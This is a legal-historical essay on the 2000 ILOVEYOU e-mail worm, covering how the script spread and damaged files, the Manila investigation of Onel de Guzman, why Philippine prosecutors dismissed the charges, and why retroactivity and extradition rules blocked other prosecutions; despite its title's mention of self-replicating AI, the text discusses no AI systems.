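# The ILOVEYOU case: a computer worm, a missing criminal law, and what it means for banning self-replicating AI

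## The ILOVEYOU worm and the investigation in Manila

ILOVEYOU was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, that spread by e-mail from Manila to much of the world on 4 May 2000. Newspapers called it a virus, or the "Love Bug". Within days investigators had traced it to the Manila flat of Onel de Guzman, a 23-year-old computer student. They filed charges against him in June, prosecutors dismissed them in August, and no court ever tried anyone for the worm. The usual explanation is that the Philippines had no law against what de Guzman had done. Proposals to ban AI systems that copy themselves raise a similar worry, that a program could spread to countries where the law doesn't apply, so it matters whether the explanation is right.

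This account is at best incomplete. It leaves out how little the investigators could prove, and it treats several acts as one. "Releasing a worm" is too loose a description for criminal law. Every offence has elements, the separate facts that a prosecutor must all prove to get a conviction, so which offences might apply depends on exactly what the program did to a machine.

### What the worm did on a machine

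The worm arrived as an e-mail with the subject line ILOVEYOU and a short message asking the reader to open an attached love letter. The attachment was named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. Windows normally hid the endings of familiar file types, so many recipients saw a name ending in .TXT, which marks a harmless text file. The real ending, .vbs, marks a Visual Basic script, a list of commands that Windows carries out when the user opens the file. The e-mail did no harm unless the recipient opened the attachment, but many did, partly because the message usually came from someone they knew.

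Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the University of California at Davis, analyzed the script within a week. According to his *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm* (Bishop, 2000), the script first wrote three copies of itself to the disk, two of them under names resembling those of Windows system files. It then changed the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings, so that those two copies would run every time Windows started.

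The worm then tried to install a second program, which stole passwords. It reset the home page of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, to one of four addresses at the Manila provider Sky Internet. Each address led to a file called WIN-BUGSFIX.exe, a name that suggested a repair for Windows. The worm left the download to the browser, which requested the file the next time the user opened the home page and prompted the user to save or run it. The user therefore had to click carelessly a second time for the program to run.

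The worm then used Microsoft's mail program Outlook to send itself to the entries in all of the victim's address books. It recorded each address so that nobody received it twice from the same machine. Because of a bug that Bishop found, it sent no mail to an address list with only one entry. The worm also prepared a web page through which it could spread over Internet Relay Chat, a system of online chat rooms.

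After mailing itself out, the worm searched the machine's drives and any connected network drives. It overwrote script files, replaced JPEG pictures with copies of itself, and hid MP3 music files and created copies of itself with matching names. Anyone who clicked on what looked like a photograph started the worm again. CERT/CC (2000), the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that recovering the overwritten files would be difficult and perhaps impossible.

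To a prosecutor, these are different acts. Overwriting somebody's pictures is damage to property, and a Department of Justice source in The Philippine Star's *'Love Bug' hackers fall* (2000) thought malicious mischief was the only charge that came close. Collecting passwords looks more like theft or fraud. The copying and mailing spread ILOVEYOU around the world, but Bickers (2000) reported from Manila in *Love Bug* that the Philippines had no law specifically against spreading such a program.

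The password theft seems largely to have failed. Sky Internet soon took the server with the password program offline, and CNN (2020) concluded that the author apparently never managed to use what the program had collected. The stolen data was meant to go to two prepaid e-mail accounts at Access Net, another local provider. *FBI investigates e-mails sent to virus author* (Teves, 2000) reports that each account received about 2,500 messages before both stopped working early on 5 May. Access Net's chief operating officer, Jose Carlotta, called the accounts a "catch basin" for stolen information, but said that most of the messages came from angry victims. Prosecutors bringing a charge based on stolen passwords would therefore have little evidence that anyone had used the victims' accounts or gained money.

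### Spread and damage

Two weeks after the outbreak, Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, described the worm's spread to a Senate subcommittee. According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), the worm began to multiply during office hours in the Far East, reached Western Europe as people there started work, and was in American inboxes by morning. By six that evening, CERT/CC had received more than 400 direct reports, covering over 420,000 Internet hosts. Four days later, the totals were 650 sites and 500,000 systems.

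ILOVEYOU came out on a Thursday and mailed itself to every address it found, whereas Melissa, a similar program of March 1999, had come out at a weekend and mailed itself only to the first 50. According to the U.S. Army's *'I Love You' Virus* (2000), ILOVEYOU spread about 15 times as fast as Melissa. The British House of Commons shut down its e-mail for about two hours, and the worm also affected Ford, the Pentagon and Belgium's banking system, among others. Of 20 US federal agencies that Brock's office contacted, only seven escaped widespread infection, largely because they used mail software other than Outlook. Bishop concluded that the worm used no new techniques and could have done far more damage than it did.

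The damage the worm caused is much less certain than the usual figure of 10 billion dollars suggests. Brian Martin, a security specialist, traced the damage figures through the press and found that only two companies had supplied them: ICSA.net, a security firm, and Computer Economics, a research firm in California. *Social aspects of the Love Bug virus* (Martin, 2000) gives the range of their estimates for the first day as 1 billion to 2.61 billion dollars.

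An analyst at Computer Economics told Ruston (2000), in *Computer Virus Impact*, that about 45 million people had received the e-mail and roughly half of them had suffered a significant delay, at a cost the firm set at 100 dollars a user. For 22.5 million users, that comes to 2.25 billion dollars, which fits the firm's estimate for the first day. The 10 billion figure was its forecast for the first week, but its own count had reached only 6.7 billion on 10 May. Martin noticed that by the end of the month a news agency report was again giving 10 billion, without a source. Computer Economics later settled on about 7.75 billion, the figure in SC Magazine's *MyDoom rings up $4 billion in damage*. CNN gives 10 billion as an FBI estimate, and Cohen's *School for Hackers* goes as high as 15 billion.

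The 45 million figure has changed in a similar way. It was originally an estimate of how many people received the message, many of whom must have deleted it. Later reports, such as the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*, use it as a count of infected machines.

Brock told the senators that estimates ran from 100 million to over 10 billion dollars and that his office had no basis for judging the total. Lost productivity is hard to measure, and companies seldom disclose their losses in full. The testimony's figures for individual agencies are smaller and more reliable. NASA had at least 1,000 damaged files, some of them beyond recovery, and the Department of Labor spent about 2,800 hours of staff and contractor time. These figures agree with *Love bug costs billions*, in which Masterson (2000) found that most of the cost came from extra programming hours and lost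 work. If so, most of the harm was interrupted work, and a charge of damaging property would have covered only the rest.

### From the script to the flat in Pandacan

The script's opening lines contain the nickname "spyder", the name GRAMMERSoft Group, the words "Manila, Philippines" and the remark "i hate go to school". The University of Virginia's *Manifest* (2000) reprints these lines for a computer security class. GRAMMERSoft was a small group of students at AMA Computer College in Manila who wrote programs for money, including thesis projects for other students.

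A signature in a text file proves little, since anyone can type one, and the accounts behind the worm were not much better evidence. Access Net sold its prepaid accounts on plastic cards, like phone cards, and asked buyers for no personal details. The National Bureau of Investigation, the Philippine detective agency, later established that the four web addresses at Sky Internet belonged to customers whose accounts someone had hacked; a report on the mailing list Information Security News names them. Investigators got a street address by tracing the worm to a telephone line in a flat in Pandacan, a lower-middle-class district of Manila, according to Digital Journal's *Student Named In love Bug Probe*.

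The Bureau watched the flat from Saturday 6 May but could not get a search warrant until Monday, because hacking was not a crime under Philippine law, according to another report on Information Security News. The Bureau's director, Federico Opinion, told reporters, "We have no law on this so we are looking for a law." In Washington, the FBI's Michael Vatis expressed concern about the delay, since a suspect can wipe or discard a hard drive in minutes.

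The principle of legality barred him from stretching the nearest statute to fit, because a state may not punish anyone for an act that no law made a crime at the time. The missing law was also an obstacle to extraditing a suspect to the United States. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries. Before any suspect was charged, the Department of Justice ruled out extradition for an attack launched from the Philippines.

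Sixteen agents raided the flat at about 4 p.m. on 8 May, with American officials present. They found hundreds of computer magazines, cables and cut telephone wires, but no computer. One agent told The Philippine Star that the occupants seemed to have expected the visit. The Bureau took telephones, accessories and 17 diskettes, which the FBI copied. Pinsent Masons' *Love Bug suspect released* reports that Opinion's office had no computers and depended on what the FBI and the Internet providers told it.

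That day agents arrested Reonel Ramones, a bank employee who shared the flat with his girlfriend, Irene de Guzman, and her brother Onel. (Ryu (2000), in *Philippines / Love Bug Indictment*, mistakenly reports that Onel de Guzman was arrested on 8 May.) Ramones went free the next day for lack of evidence. His relatives had already cast suspicion on the flat's third resident, describing in Associated Press' *'Love Bug' Virus Suspect Arrested* (2000) a computer that was almost always locked in that resident's room.

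### The thesis, the diskettes and the press conference

On 10 May the college gave reporters that resident's name, Onel de Guzman. He had submitted a thesis proposal called "Email Password Sender Trojan", which the college had rejected on 24 February. A Trojan is a program that hides a harmful function behind a harmless appearance. De Guzman's was meant to "steal and retrieve Internet accounts of the victim's computer" so that its users could go online without paying. Cohen reports that internet access in Manila could cost three dollars an hour, at a time when the average weekly income was below 20 dollars. The dean wrote "This is illegal" on the proposal and added that the college did not produce burglars, according to *College tries to distance itself from central 'Love Bug' suspect* in The Irish Times, which saw a copy.

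De Guzman's proposal plainly resembled WIN-BUGSFIX.exe, which made him the chief suspect. But he had proposed a password stealer, and his stated reasons for the study were all about free browsing and did not involve a program that mails itself to strangers. Officials suspected that someone had combined his work with that of a fellow student, Michael Buen. The college had accepted Buen's thesis, a program that let a user make many copies of a file.

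The diskettes implicated Buen more than de Guzman. *Virus probe points to AMA grad* (Aravilla, 2000) reported that one of them, "Diskette 17", held a program apparently written by Buen that was similar to the worm, along with a threat to release another if he did not find a steady job. The program's code acknowledged about 40 people by name. Buen denied everything, and his lawyer pointed out that anyone can put a name on a diskette (Teves, 2000, *Philippine investigators question former students in 'Love Bug' case*).

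De Guzman appeared at a press conference on 11 May but let his lawyer do most of the talking. Asked whether he might have released the worm by accident, he replied, "It is possible." He would not say whether he had written it. The lawyer said that his clients had broken no law and had no reason to give themselves up without a subpoena or a warrant (Bickers 2000, *Philippines*).

The answer was a useful defence because most serious offences require a mental element, meaning a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a man who released a program by mistake may lack it. The investigators did not believe the release was a mistake, but they disagreed about the motive. Carlos Caabay, the Bureau's deputy director, thought de Guzman wanted revenge for his failure to graduate. Nelson Bartolome, who led the inquiry, believed that the release was deliberate but the scale of the damage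 was unexpected. As evidence against an accident, The Philippine Star's *'Love bug' hacker is Pandacan man, 23* reported a technical consultant's statement that the worm had been on Sky Internet's servers since 28 April, six days before the outbreak.

The Bureau doubted at the time that it had enough proof, although CNN's reconstruction holds that the only problem was the lack of a law. *Love Bug Probe* (Bickers, 2000) reports that on 12 May Caabay told a news conference that the evidence was insufficient, that the computer was still missing and that the case against Ramones might collapse. When the Bureau filed charges against de Guzman in June, its evidence included the thesis, the providers' logs and one diskette with a similar program. This was a reasonable basis for suspicion, but three people had lived with that telephone line, and without the computer nothing showed which of them had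 been at the keyboard.

### The admission of 2019

In April 2019 the British journalist Geoff White tracked de Guzman down at a phone repair stall in a Manila shopping mall. In the interview, which White published in May 2020, de Guzman said that he had written and released the worm alone and that Buen had nothing to do with it. His mother had hidden the computer before the police came. According to White in Computer Weekly's *Revealed*, she overlooked the diskettes, which carried his classmates' names.

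By this account, the worm grew out of an earlier password stealer. De Guzman had sent that program only to people in the Philippines, whom he met in chat rooms, because only local passwords were useful to him. In the spring of 2000 he added a function that mailed the program to a victim's contacts, and he gave the attachment a title he thought would tempt people anywhere. He sent the first copy to someone in Singapore and went out drinking. He said he had not expected it to reach Europe and the United States.

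This is one man's recollection, given to one journalist long after any risk of prosecution had faded, but it agrees with what the investigators found and failed to find in the flat. It also rules out an accidental release. A person who writes a mailing function, chooses a lure for it and sends the program abroad intends it to spread, even if he badly misjudges how far. De Guzman said the worm was a way to get free Internet access, but neither of White's two articles explains why a program for stealing passwords also overwrote people's photographs.

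## Why the charges against Onel de Guzman were dismissed

The lawyers also cared whether ILOVEYOU was a tool for stealing passwords or for destroying files. The only serious offence the National Bureau of Investigation could find was a kind of fraud, and a senior Department of Justice official thought that hackers destroy things rather than defraud people. In August 2000 the Department dismissed the charges because it held that the fraud law did not apply to hacking and found the evidence of theft too weak. Later accounts have often merged these two grounds into one.

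### The memorandum and the complaint

After a long search for a law they could use, the Bureau's investigators had settled on Republic Act 8484, the Access Devices Regulation Act of 1998, which Congress had passed mainly against credit-card fraud. *Philippines seek cybercrime law* (Teves, 2000) reported that by 17 May the Chief State Counsel, Elmer Bautista, had advised the secretary of justice in a memorandum that prosecutors could not use the Act against the suspects, because it did not cover computer hacking or its effects. Bautista added that a hacker's intention "is not to defraud but to destroy files". The Bureau said it would not question the decision.

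The memorandum was one official's advice to the head of the Department and bound no court, though newspapers called it a ruling. It mattered because the state prosecutors who would decide the case worked for the same Department. In June they closed the case against Reonel Ramones, who shared the flat with de Guzman. According to Pinsent Masons' *case dropped against love bug suspect*, the senior state prosecutor, Jaafar Dimaampao, conceded that no law applied. The authorities had also failed to produce the evidence they needed.

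On 29 June the Bureau filed a complaint against de Guzman under the Act anyway, and added a charge of theft. "We believe now that we have a good case against him," its director, Federico Opinion, said in Reuters' *Suspect Charged in Love Bug Case* (2000). Seven weeks earlier his deputy had called the evidence in the case against Ramones insufficient, and little new evidence seems to have emerged since. The Bureau had known of the thesis, the logs and the diskette by mid-May, and only the tracing of the four hacked accounts at Sky Internet may have been newer.

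The complaint at least required de Guzman to respond. He had not spoken to the Bureau, and his lawyer had said he would answer a summons only after formal charges. The Bureau could not take such a case to court itself, so it had to file a complaint with the Philippine Department of Justice, whose prosecutors then held a preliminary investigation. They would summon de Guzman, receive his sworn reply and evidence, and decide whether the case was strong enough to go to court.

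Reports differ on what the Bureau alleged. E-Commerce Times' *‘Love Bug’ Suspect To Be Charged* lists malicious mischief, the offence of deliberately damaging property, alongside the Access Devices Act. But that article appeared before the Bureau had filed anything and relied on unnamed press reports. Reuters and Ryu, both reporting on the day of the filing, name theft instead, as does The Philippine Star a year later. The Bureau almost certainly alleged theft. Malicious mischief is still worth examining because it comes closest to what the worm did to people's files.

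### Were the passwords "access devices"?

The *Access Devices Regulation Act of 1998* (Congress of the Philippines, 1998) defines an access device as "any card, plate, code, account number", any of several other identifiers, or "other means of account access" that a person can use to get money, goods, services or anything else of value. An access device is "unauthorized" if, among other things, it was stolen or obtained "with intent to defraud".

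A password for a dial-up Internet account seems to fit the definition, because it is a code that opens an account and lets whoever has it use a service the subscriber pays for. The definition does not require a bank or a plastic card.

Bernard Joseph Malibiran, then a recent law graduate in Manila, went through the Act to see whether it covered phishing, which means tricking people into giving away personal details. Malibiran (2008), in *Are We Ready for Another Love Bug?*, accepted that account numbers, PINs and other means of account access could qualify, though a name or a birthday would not. The difficulty lay in the list of prohibited acts. The relevant paragraphs punish what a person does with somebody else's access device after getting it, and Malibiran found none that clearly punished the taking itself. Four of them come closest to the worm:

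| Paragraph of Section 9 | What it punishes | What prosecutors needed to prove about de Guzman |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Trafficking in unauthorized access devices, which includes getting control of them in order to pass them on | That he controlled stolen passwords and meant to hand them to others |
| (c) | Using an unauthorized access device "with intent to defraud" | That he logged in with somebody else's password to get something he had not paid for |
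| (j) | Obtaining anything of value through an access device, with intent to defraud or to gain, "and fleeing thereafter" | That he gained something, and then fled |
| (k) | Possessing an access device, or material on which one is written, without the owner's authority | That stolen passwords reached a mailbox or disk of his |

Paragraph (k) was the easiest to satisfy because it does not mention fraud. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress made unauthorized possession prima facie evidence of an intent to defraud, which means that possession is enough to establish intent unless the suspect rebuts it. A prosecutor who found the passwords in de Guzman's possession would not have needed other evidence that he intended to defraud anyone.

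The password theft had apparently failed, but under Section 12 a person who does everything the offence requires and fails for reasons beyond his control still faces two-thirds of the penalty. The prison term for a first offence under any of the four paragraphs was six to ten years, so a failed one could have brought between four years and six years eight months. The Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules* and most other reports gave a maximum of 20 years, but that applied only to people with an earlier conviction under the Act, and no report mentions one for de Guzman.

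Bautista was right that the Act does not mention hacking, but that does little to show that the Act didn't apply. Congress defined these offences by what the offender holds and what he does with it, and left open how he got it. Someone who collects an account number with a program holds the same thing as someone who copies it from a receipt.

His remark about intention is weaker still. It is a generalization about hackers, but a prosecutor has to show what the accused intended. De Guzman had stated at least one intention in his thesis proposal, which was to go online free through other people's accounts. Getting a paid service at a stranger's expense is a fairly ordinary kind of fraud. The worm also destroyed files, but a person can intend both fraud and damage.

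Bautista's conclusion is easier to defend than his reasons. Congress said in the Act that its concern was access devices "in commercial transactions", and much of the text covers credit-card advertising, sales slips and reports to the Credit Card Association of the Philippines. Philippine courts also read criminal statutes narrowly. Malibiran cites the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in Laurel v. Abrogar, a case about the alleged theft of international telephone calls. The court held that judges may not stretch a criminal statute beyond the fair meaning of its words, even if they think Congress should have covered more.

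The Bureau's reading of the Act fits the text better on the stolen passwords. The rule of strict reading could have led a cautious lawyer to doubt that the Act covered Internet passwords, but that rule applies mainly to ambiguous wording, and "other means of account access" is broad rather than ambiguous. Bautista was right about the rest of the worm, because nothing in the Act covers a program that mails itself to strangers and overwrites their pictures. Even a conviction would therefore have punished only the password theft, which seems to have been the part of ILOVEYOU that worked least well.

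### Theft

The Bureau could add a theft charge because the Act expressly allowed charges under the Philippine Legislature's *Revised Penal Code* (1930), the country's main criminal statute. Article 308 of the Code defines theft as taking another person's personal property without consent and with intent to gain, but without violence or force.

The prosecution could show a lack of consent, since a user who opens a love letter does not agree to hand over passwords. It is less clear that anyone had taken "personal property", because copying a password leaves the owner with it and there is no physical object to carry off. In Laurel v. Abrogar the Supreme Court held that, as a general rule, only movable physical things can be the subject of theft, and Malibiran concluded that personal information fell outside the theft article. The court reversed its decision in 2009 and accepted that a telephone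 company's service could be stolen, but prosecutors in 2000 had neither ruling to guide them.

A charge of stealing Internet time might have fared better. It would have required a subscriber whose time had been used, and preferably the value of that time in pesos, because the Revised Penal Code bases the penalty for theft on the value of the stolen property. The obvious candidates were the four Sky Internet customers with hacked accounts.

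The Dutch trade paper Computable reported that the prosecutors had found no evidence that de Guzman wanted to make money from the worm. Opinion disagreed, saying that he had clearly meant to profit, but did not explain how. If Computable described the prosecutors' reasoning correctly, they read the statutory article too narrowly. It requires an intent to gain and does not mention money, and a student who avoids paying for Internet access has gained something. The thesis proposal was decent evidence of that intent.

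The evidence that de Guzman had actually taken anything was much weaker. The Bureau could point to a written plan for stealing passwords and two mailboxes set up to receive them, but the published accounts of its case mention no password that it could show he had received, let alone used.

### Malicious mischief

Under Article 327 of the Code, anyone who "deliberately" damages another person's property commits malicious mischief, unless the damage falls under arson or the other crimes of destruction.

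This describes what happened to the victims' files better than either charge the Bureau chose. The Legislature of 1930 did not consider whether overwriting a file on a working disk damages property. But that objection is weaker here than it is for the passwords, because the owner of an overwritten photograph has lost it.

De Guzman's suggestion of an accident mattered because of the word "deliberately". But an accident would not necessarily have cleared him, since the Code also recognizes felonies committed through imprudence or lack of foresight. Its Article 365 sets a fine for damaging property through reckless imprudence. No report mentions prosecutors considering this charge, although it fitted his suggestion of an accident, the only thing he had been willing to say in public.

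The Bureau may have looked beyond the Code because the Access Devices Act carried a heavier penalty, six to ten years in prison. For ordinary mischief that did more than 1,000 pesos of damage, the Code allowed at most six months. The Justice Department source who had thought this charge the closest fit told The Philippine Star that the minimum was six months, but that matches only the special cases in Article 328, such as damage done to obstruct public functions or damage to an archive. Article 330 set a longer term for damaging telegraph or telephone lines, but ILOVEYOU clogged mail servers and left the lines intact.

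### The dismissal and the request to reconsider

The Department dismissed both charges on 21 August. It ruled that the credit-card law did not apply to computer hacking and that investigators had not presented adequate evidence of theft, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*.

The access-device charge was therefore the only one that failed because no law covered the conduct. The Department rejected the theft charge for insufficient evidence, which implied that theft was at least a possible charge and that a better-documented complaint might have gone further. Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped*, which relied on the Associated Press, also gave both grounds for dismissal.

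Accounts of the dismissal soon left out the second ground, lack of evidence. Two days after the dismissal, Reuters' *Virus Suspect is Really Wanted* (2000) mentioned only the lack of a law, and The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man* did the same in September. In 2008 Malibiran wrote that the Philippines had failed to prosecute because it lacked a law, not because it lacked evidence, which contradicts what the Department reportedly decided.

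The Department's written resolution would show exactly how it reasoned, but it is hard to get. The Philippine Department of Justice (2021) refused a researcher's freedom-of-information request for it and said that such requests had to go to its docket section, which checks whether the applicant is entitled to a copy. The request gives the case title as "National Bureau of Investigation, Sky Internet vs. Onel De Guzman", so the Internet provider was apparently a complainant too.

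In early September the Bureau asked the Department to reconsider, arguing that the prosecutors had ignored the use of the worm to break into computer systems. Opinion said more precisely in BBC News' *Plea to revive Love Bug charges* (2000) that what mattered was that de Guzman had "used an unauthorised access device". His Bureau was now asking the Department to abandon Bautista's reading, which the Bureau had declined to question in May.

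As far as anyone knows, the worm's author never used the passwords it collected, so by "used" Opinion may have meant only that the worm stole them. But his argument fits the four hacked accounts at Sky Internet much better. The password program sat on those accounts' web pages, so somebody had probably logged in to them to put it there. That would count as using a stolen access device in the sense of paragraph (c), with Sky Internet as a local victim. If this was the Bureau's argument, it was the best one it had, but the Bureau still had to show that de Guzman was the one who logged in.

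The outcome of the request is unclear. In May 2001 Efren Meneses, the head of the Bureau's computer crime division, told The Philippine Star (*Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect*, 2001) that "the court" had allowed de Guzman's lawyer a final argument, and that the case would then be ready for a decision that month. No earlier report describes the case reaching a court, so Meneses was probably waiting for the Department's decision.

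There seems to be no published record of that decision. Two years later, in The Philippine Star's *FBI still out to get virus man* (2003), Ricardo Diaz, chief of the Bureau's Interpol division, spoke of possible American charges and did not mention a pending Philippine case. The request had most likely failed or lapsed by then, but it is not known when or on what ground.

### Would a better law have convicted him?

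Suppose the Philippines had already made it a crime in May 2000 to knowingly release a program that copies itself onto other people's computers without their permission. Prosecutors would have had little trouble proving what ILOVEYOU did or that its victims had not agreed to it, since anyone could read the script and there were many victims. Prosecutors would also have had to prove that de Guzman released it and that he did so knowingly.

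The Bureau would have struggled to prove from its evidence that de Guzman was the worm's author. The telephone line was shared and the prepaid mailboxes were anonymous, so neither identified one person. Before the raid, one of the Bureau's sources had said that "anybody could have used" the computer behind the worm. The thesis did not cover the mailing function, and the defence could have used the Bureau's diskette, which pointed to Michael Buen, to suggest another author.

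The evidence that he acted knowingly was no stronger. De Guzman had admitted only that he might have released the worm by accident. The worm was reportedly on Sky Internet's servers days before the outbreak, which made an accident less likely but did not show who had put it there.

The evidence against de Guzman was a thesis, some logs and another student's diskette. If a law had covered his alleged conduct, this would probably have been enough to bring him before a judge. Prosecutors need only probable cause for that, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and I would be surprised if a court had found this evidence sufficient.

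The lack of a hacking law may also have weakened the evidence. The Bureau had no offence to name to a judge, so it waited from Saturday to Monday for a search warrant, and by then the computer was gone. If de Guzman's mother hid it on the Sunday, a hacking law might have let investigators seize it first, perhaps with the worm's source code and some trace of who had written it. If she moved it on the Friday, investigators with a faster warrant would still have found the computer gone and the telephone wires cut. The threat of prosecution under the Code would have done little to deter her, since it exempts parents from punishment as accessories when they hide the instruments of a child's crime.

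Because no law prohibited spreading a computer worm, prosecutors had no charge that matched the act, and they may have lost their best evidence for the same reason. But de Guzman might still have avoided prison if Congress had passed such a law a few months earlier.

### What a judge would have had to do

If the case had reached a court and the judge had agreed with Bautista, Article 5 of the Revised Penal Code would have applied. Under Article 5, a judge faced with an act that seems to deserve punishment but that no law punishes must "render the proper decision", which in a criminal case means letting the accused go. The judge must then report to the president, through the Department of Justice, why the act should be made a crime.

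Article 5 thus keeps judges from filling a gap in the law by analogy, however harmful the act, and gives them a way to tell the government about the gap. In Laurel v. Abrogar, the Supreme Court defended the same restraint by citing the American Chief Justice John Marshall, who warned in 1820 that it was dangerous to punish an act missing from the statute merely because it is as bad as the listed acts or resembles them.

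The duty to report falls on courts, and prosecutors ended this case before any court is known to have heard it. A report would have added little by then, because President Joseph Estrada had signed a law against hacking in mid-June, two weeks before the Bureau filed its complaint.

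## Why neither a later law nor a foreign court could reach him

The Electronic Commerce Act, which Estrada signed on 14 June 2000, punished hacking with up to three years in prison, but it came 41 days after the worm, so Philippine prosecutors could not use it against de Guzman. The remaining possibility was a trial in one of the countries where ILOVEYOU had done its damage, several of which had had computer-crime laws for years. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it is less clear that a foreign trial was impossible from the start, although commentators usually treat it that way.

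### The bar on retroactive punishment

Article III, Section 22 of the 1987 Philippine constitution forbids Congress to enact an "ex post facto law", which is a law that punishes acts done before it was passed. Congress therefore could not have applied the new Act to acts committed in May. Article 21 of the Revised Penal Code likewise bars courts from punishing a felony with "any penalty not prescribed by law prior to its commission". When the Department of Justice dropped the charges in August, Pinsent Masons concluded that there would probably be no criminal prosecution over the worm.

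Both provisions express the principle of legality, which has two main justifications. The first is that people deserve fair warning. They can obey only a law that already exists, and they should be able to find out beforehand what they risk by breaking it. The second is that the principle limits the power of the state. If a legislature could make past acts criminal, it could choose whom to punish and then draft the offence around him, which is harder when the law covers only future acts and the legislature does not know who will commit them.

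The argument that de Guzman lacked fair warning is fairly weak. The dean of his college had written "This is illegal" on his thesis proposal, and nobody needs a statute to know that people don't want to lose their photographs. But the Department of Justice later disagreed with the dean about the law, and a student could hardly have worked out from the statutes what penalty he faced.

The argument about state power is much stronger in this case. Ricardo Diaz of the National Bureau of Investigation told The Philippine Star in 2003 that President Bill Clinton had called de Guzman a "cyber terrorist" who belonged in jail, and that the FBI wanted to make an example of him. Diaz also called the affair "an embarrassment to Filipinos". Such pressure gives a government a motive to write a law for one man, which Section 22 forbids.

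Any infections after 14 June would not have helped prosecutors, because de Guzman's own act, if he was the author, was releasing the worm in early May. After that, it could spread without any further action from him.

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Philippines has ratified, makes an exception to the ban on retroactive punishment for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognized by the community of nations. The exception is meant for atrocities such as war crimes. Three days after the dismissal, Voice of America (2000) cited legal experts who said that computer attacks, unlike robbery or murder, were not universally recognized as crimes. A worm would therefore have fallen outside the exception, and the Philippine constitution has no such exception anyway.

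### The same act in Manila, London and New York

Suppose that on 4 May 2000 three people release the same script, one each in Manila, London and New York, and that the police in each city can prove who did it and that it was deliberate. This sets aside the weak evidence in the real case and leaves only the legal question.

| City | Statute that fits best | Longest prison term for a first offence | Result |
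|---|---|---|---|
| Manila | Revised Penal Code, malicious mischief, for the overwritten files | Six months in an ordinary case | No charge for spreading the worm; a minor charge for the files at most |
| London | Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | Five years | Trial and probable conviction |
| New York | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5) | Five years | Trial and probable conviction |

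The Manila row leaves out the Access Devices Act, which at best covered only the stolen passwords.

In London, prosecutors would have had to prove that the defendant caused an unauthorized modification of the contents of a computer, knew that it was unauthorized, and intended to impair the computer or hinder access to its data. Overwriting a stranger's pictures meets the first condition, and someone who writes code to do that would have trouble denying the other two. Under the Act, the intent need not concern any particular computer. This matters for a worm, because its author does not know which computers it will reach.

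The American statute fits what happened even more closely. Putnam and Elliott's *International Responses to Cyber Crime* summarizes it as a ban on using a computer in interstate commerce to "transmit a program or command which damages a computer system". In 2000 prosecutors normally also had to show losses of at least 5,000 dollars within a year. The Department of Labor spent 2,800 hours on clean-up, which would have met that threshold even if each hour were valued at only two dollars. State law would have added little, since Putnam and Elliott found that few states had statutes against creating viruses and worms.

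The hypothetical New York case closely resembles a real one. David Smith, who wrote the Melissa worm and lived in neighbouring New Jersey, pleaded guilty under this Act in December 1999, and a federal judge later sentenced him to 20 months in prison.

British and American law also covered some computer crimes committed from abroad. Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies if either the offender or the modified computer was in Britain, so the worm's author committed a British offence from Manila if it altered files on even one British machine. Similarly, in 2001 a federal judge in Connecticut held that the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covered Aleksei Ivanov, who had broken into an American company's computers from Russia.

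The foreign countries had jurisdiction in at least one sense. Brenner's *Approaches to cybercrime jurisdiction* separates three powers that the word covers: to make law for an act, to bring a person before a court, and to enforce the law by arrest or punishment. A country can give itself the first by passing a statute that applies outside its territory, but it cannot send its police into another country to make an arrest. American federal courts do not start a criminal trial without the defendant, so the United States could not try de Guzman unless he was on American soil.

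### What the extradition treaty required

The two countries had an extradition treaty. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Treaty Document 104-16*, it would be the first in effect between them; they had signed another in 1981, but it never went to the Senate for approval. The new treaty, reproduced in the Senate of the Philippines' *Philippines and United States of America Extradition Treaty* (1994), came into force in November 1996, three and a half years before the worm.

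The United States would have had to charge him before requesting his extradition. Article 1 of the treaty covers only people whom the requesting country has charged or convicted, and Article 7 requires a copy of the arrest warrant and the charging document.

The request would then have had to satisfy the dual criminality clause. Under Article 2(1), an offence is extraditable if it is "punishable under the laws in both Contracting Parties" by more than a year in prison. Many older treaties list the extraditable offences by name, so a new kind of crime isn't covered until the parties amend the list. *Transnational Extradition for Computer Crimes* (Soma, Muther and Brissette, 1997) had examined how slowly extradition law responds to changes in criminal law, a particular problem for computer crime. The Philippine treaty avoids the problem of lists, and Article 2(3) adds that the two countries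 need not put the offence in the same category or call it by the same name. Dual criminality therefore depended only on whether Philippine law punished the conduct, under any heading, by more than a year in prison.

Under a clause of this kind, an American felony is not extraditable if the partner country does not treat it as a crime or punishes it by less than a year, according to a report the U.S. Congress published in the 1990s. In May 2000, spreading the worm was not a crime in the Philippines. Overwriting files fell under the Philippine offence of malicious mischief, but the ordinary maximum sentence was six months. Whether theft qualified depended on the value of what de Guzman had taken, and nobody had shown that he had taken anything.

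The remaining possible ground for extradition was the theft of passwords. The Access Devices Act set a minimum sentence of six years, far above the threshold, and even an unsuccessful attempt carried about four. American law had a matching offence, and the Philippine Congress had copied its definition of an access device almost word for word from American law. If the Act covered Internet passwords, as the Bureau believed, the password theft met the dual criminality requirement.

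Extradition might also have covered the damage. Under Article 2(5), a country that grants extradition for one extraditable offence must also grant it for others in the same request that carry sentences of less than a year, provided they meet the remaining conditions. Malicious mischief could qualify on that basis. If it had not been included, Article 13 would have limited an American court to the facts on which the Philippines had agreed to extradite him.

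The usual claim that dual criminality blocked extradition is therefore true only if Chief State Counsel Elmer Bautista read the Access Devices Act correctly. In practice, his view would have mattered a great deal. Article 17 requires the requested country to represent the requesting one in court, so government lawyers in Manila would have had to argue that the Act covered the worm after their own Department of Justice had advised that it did not.

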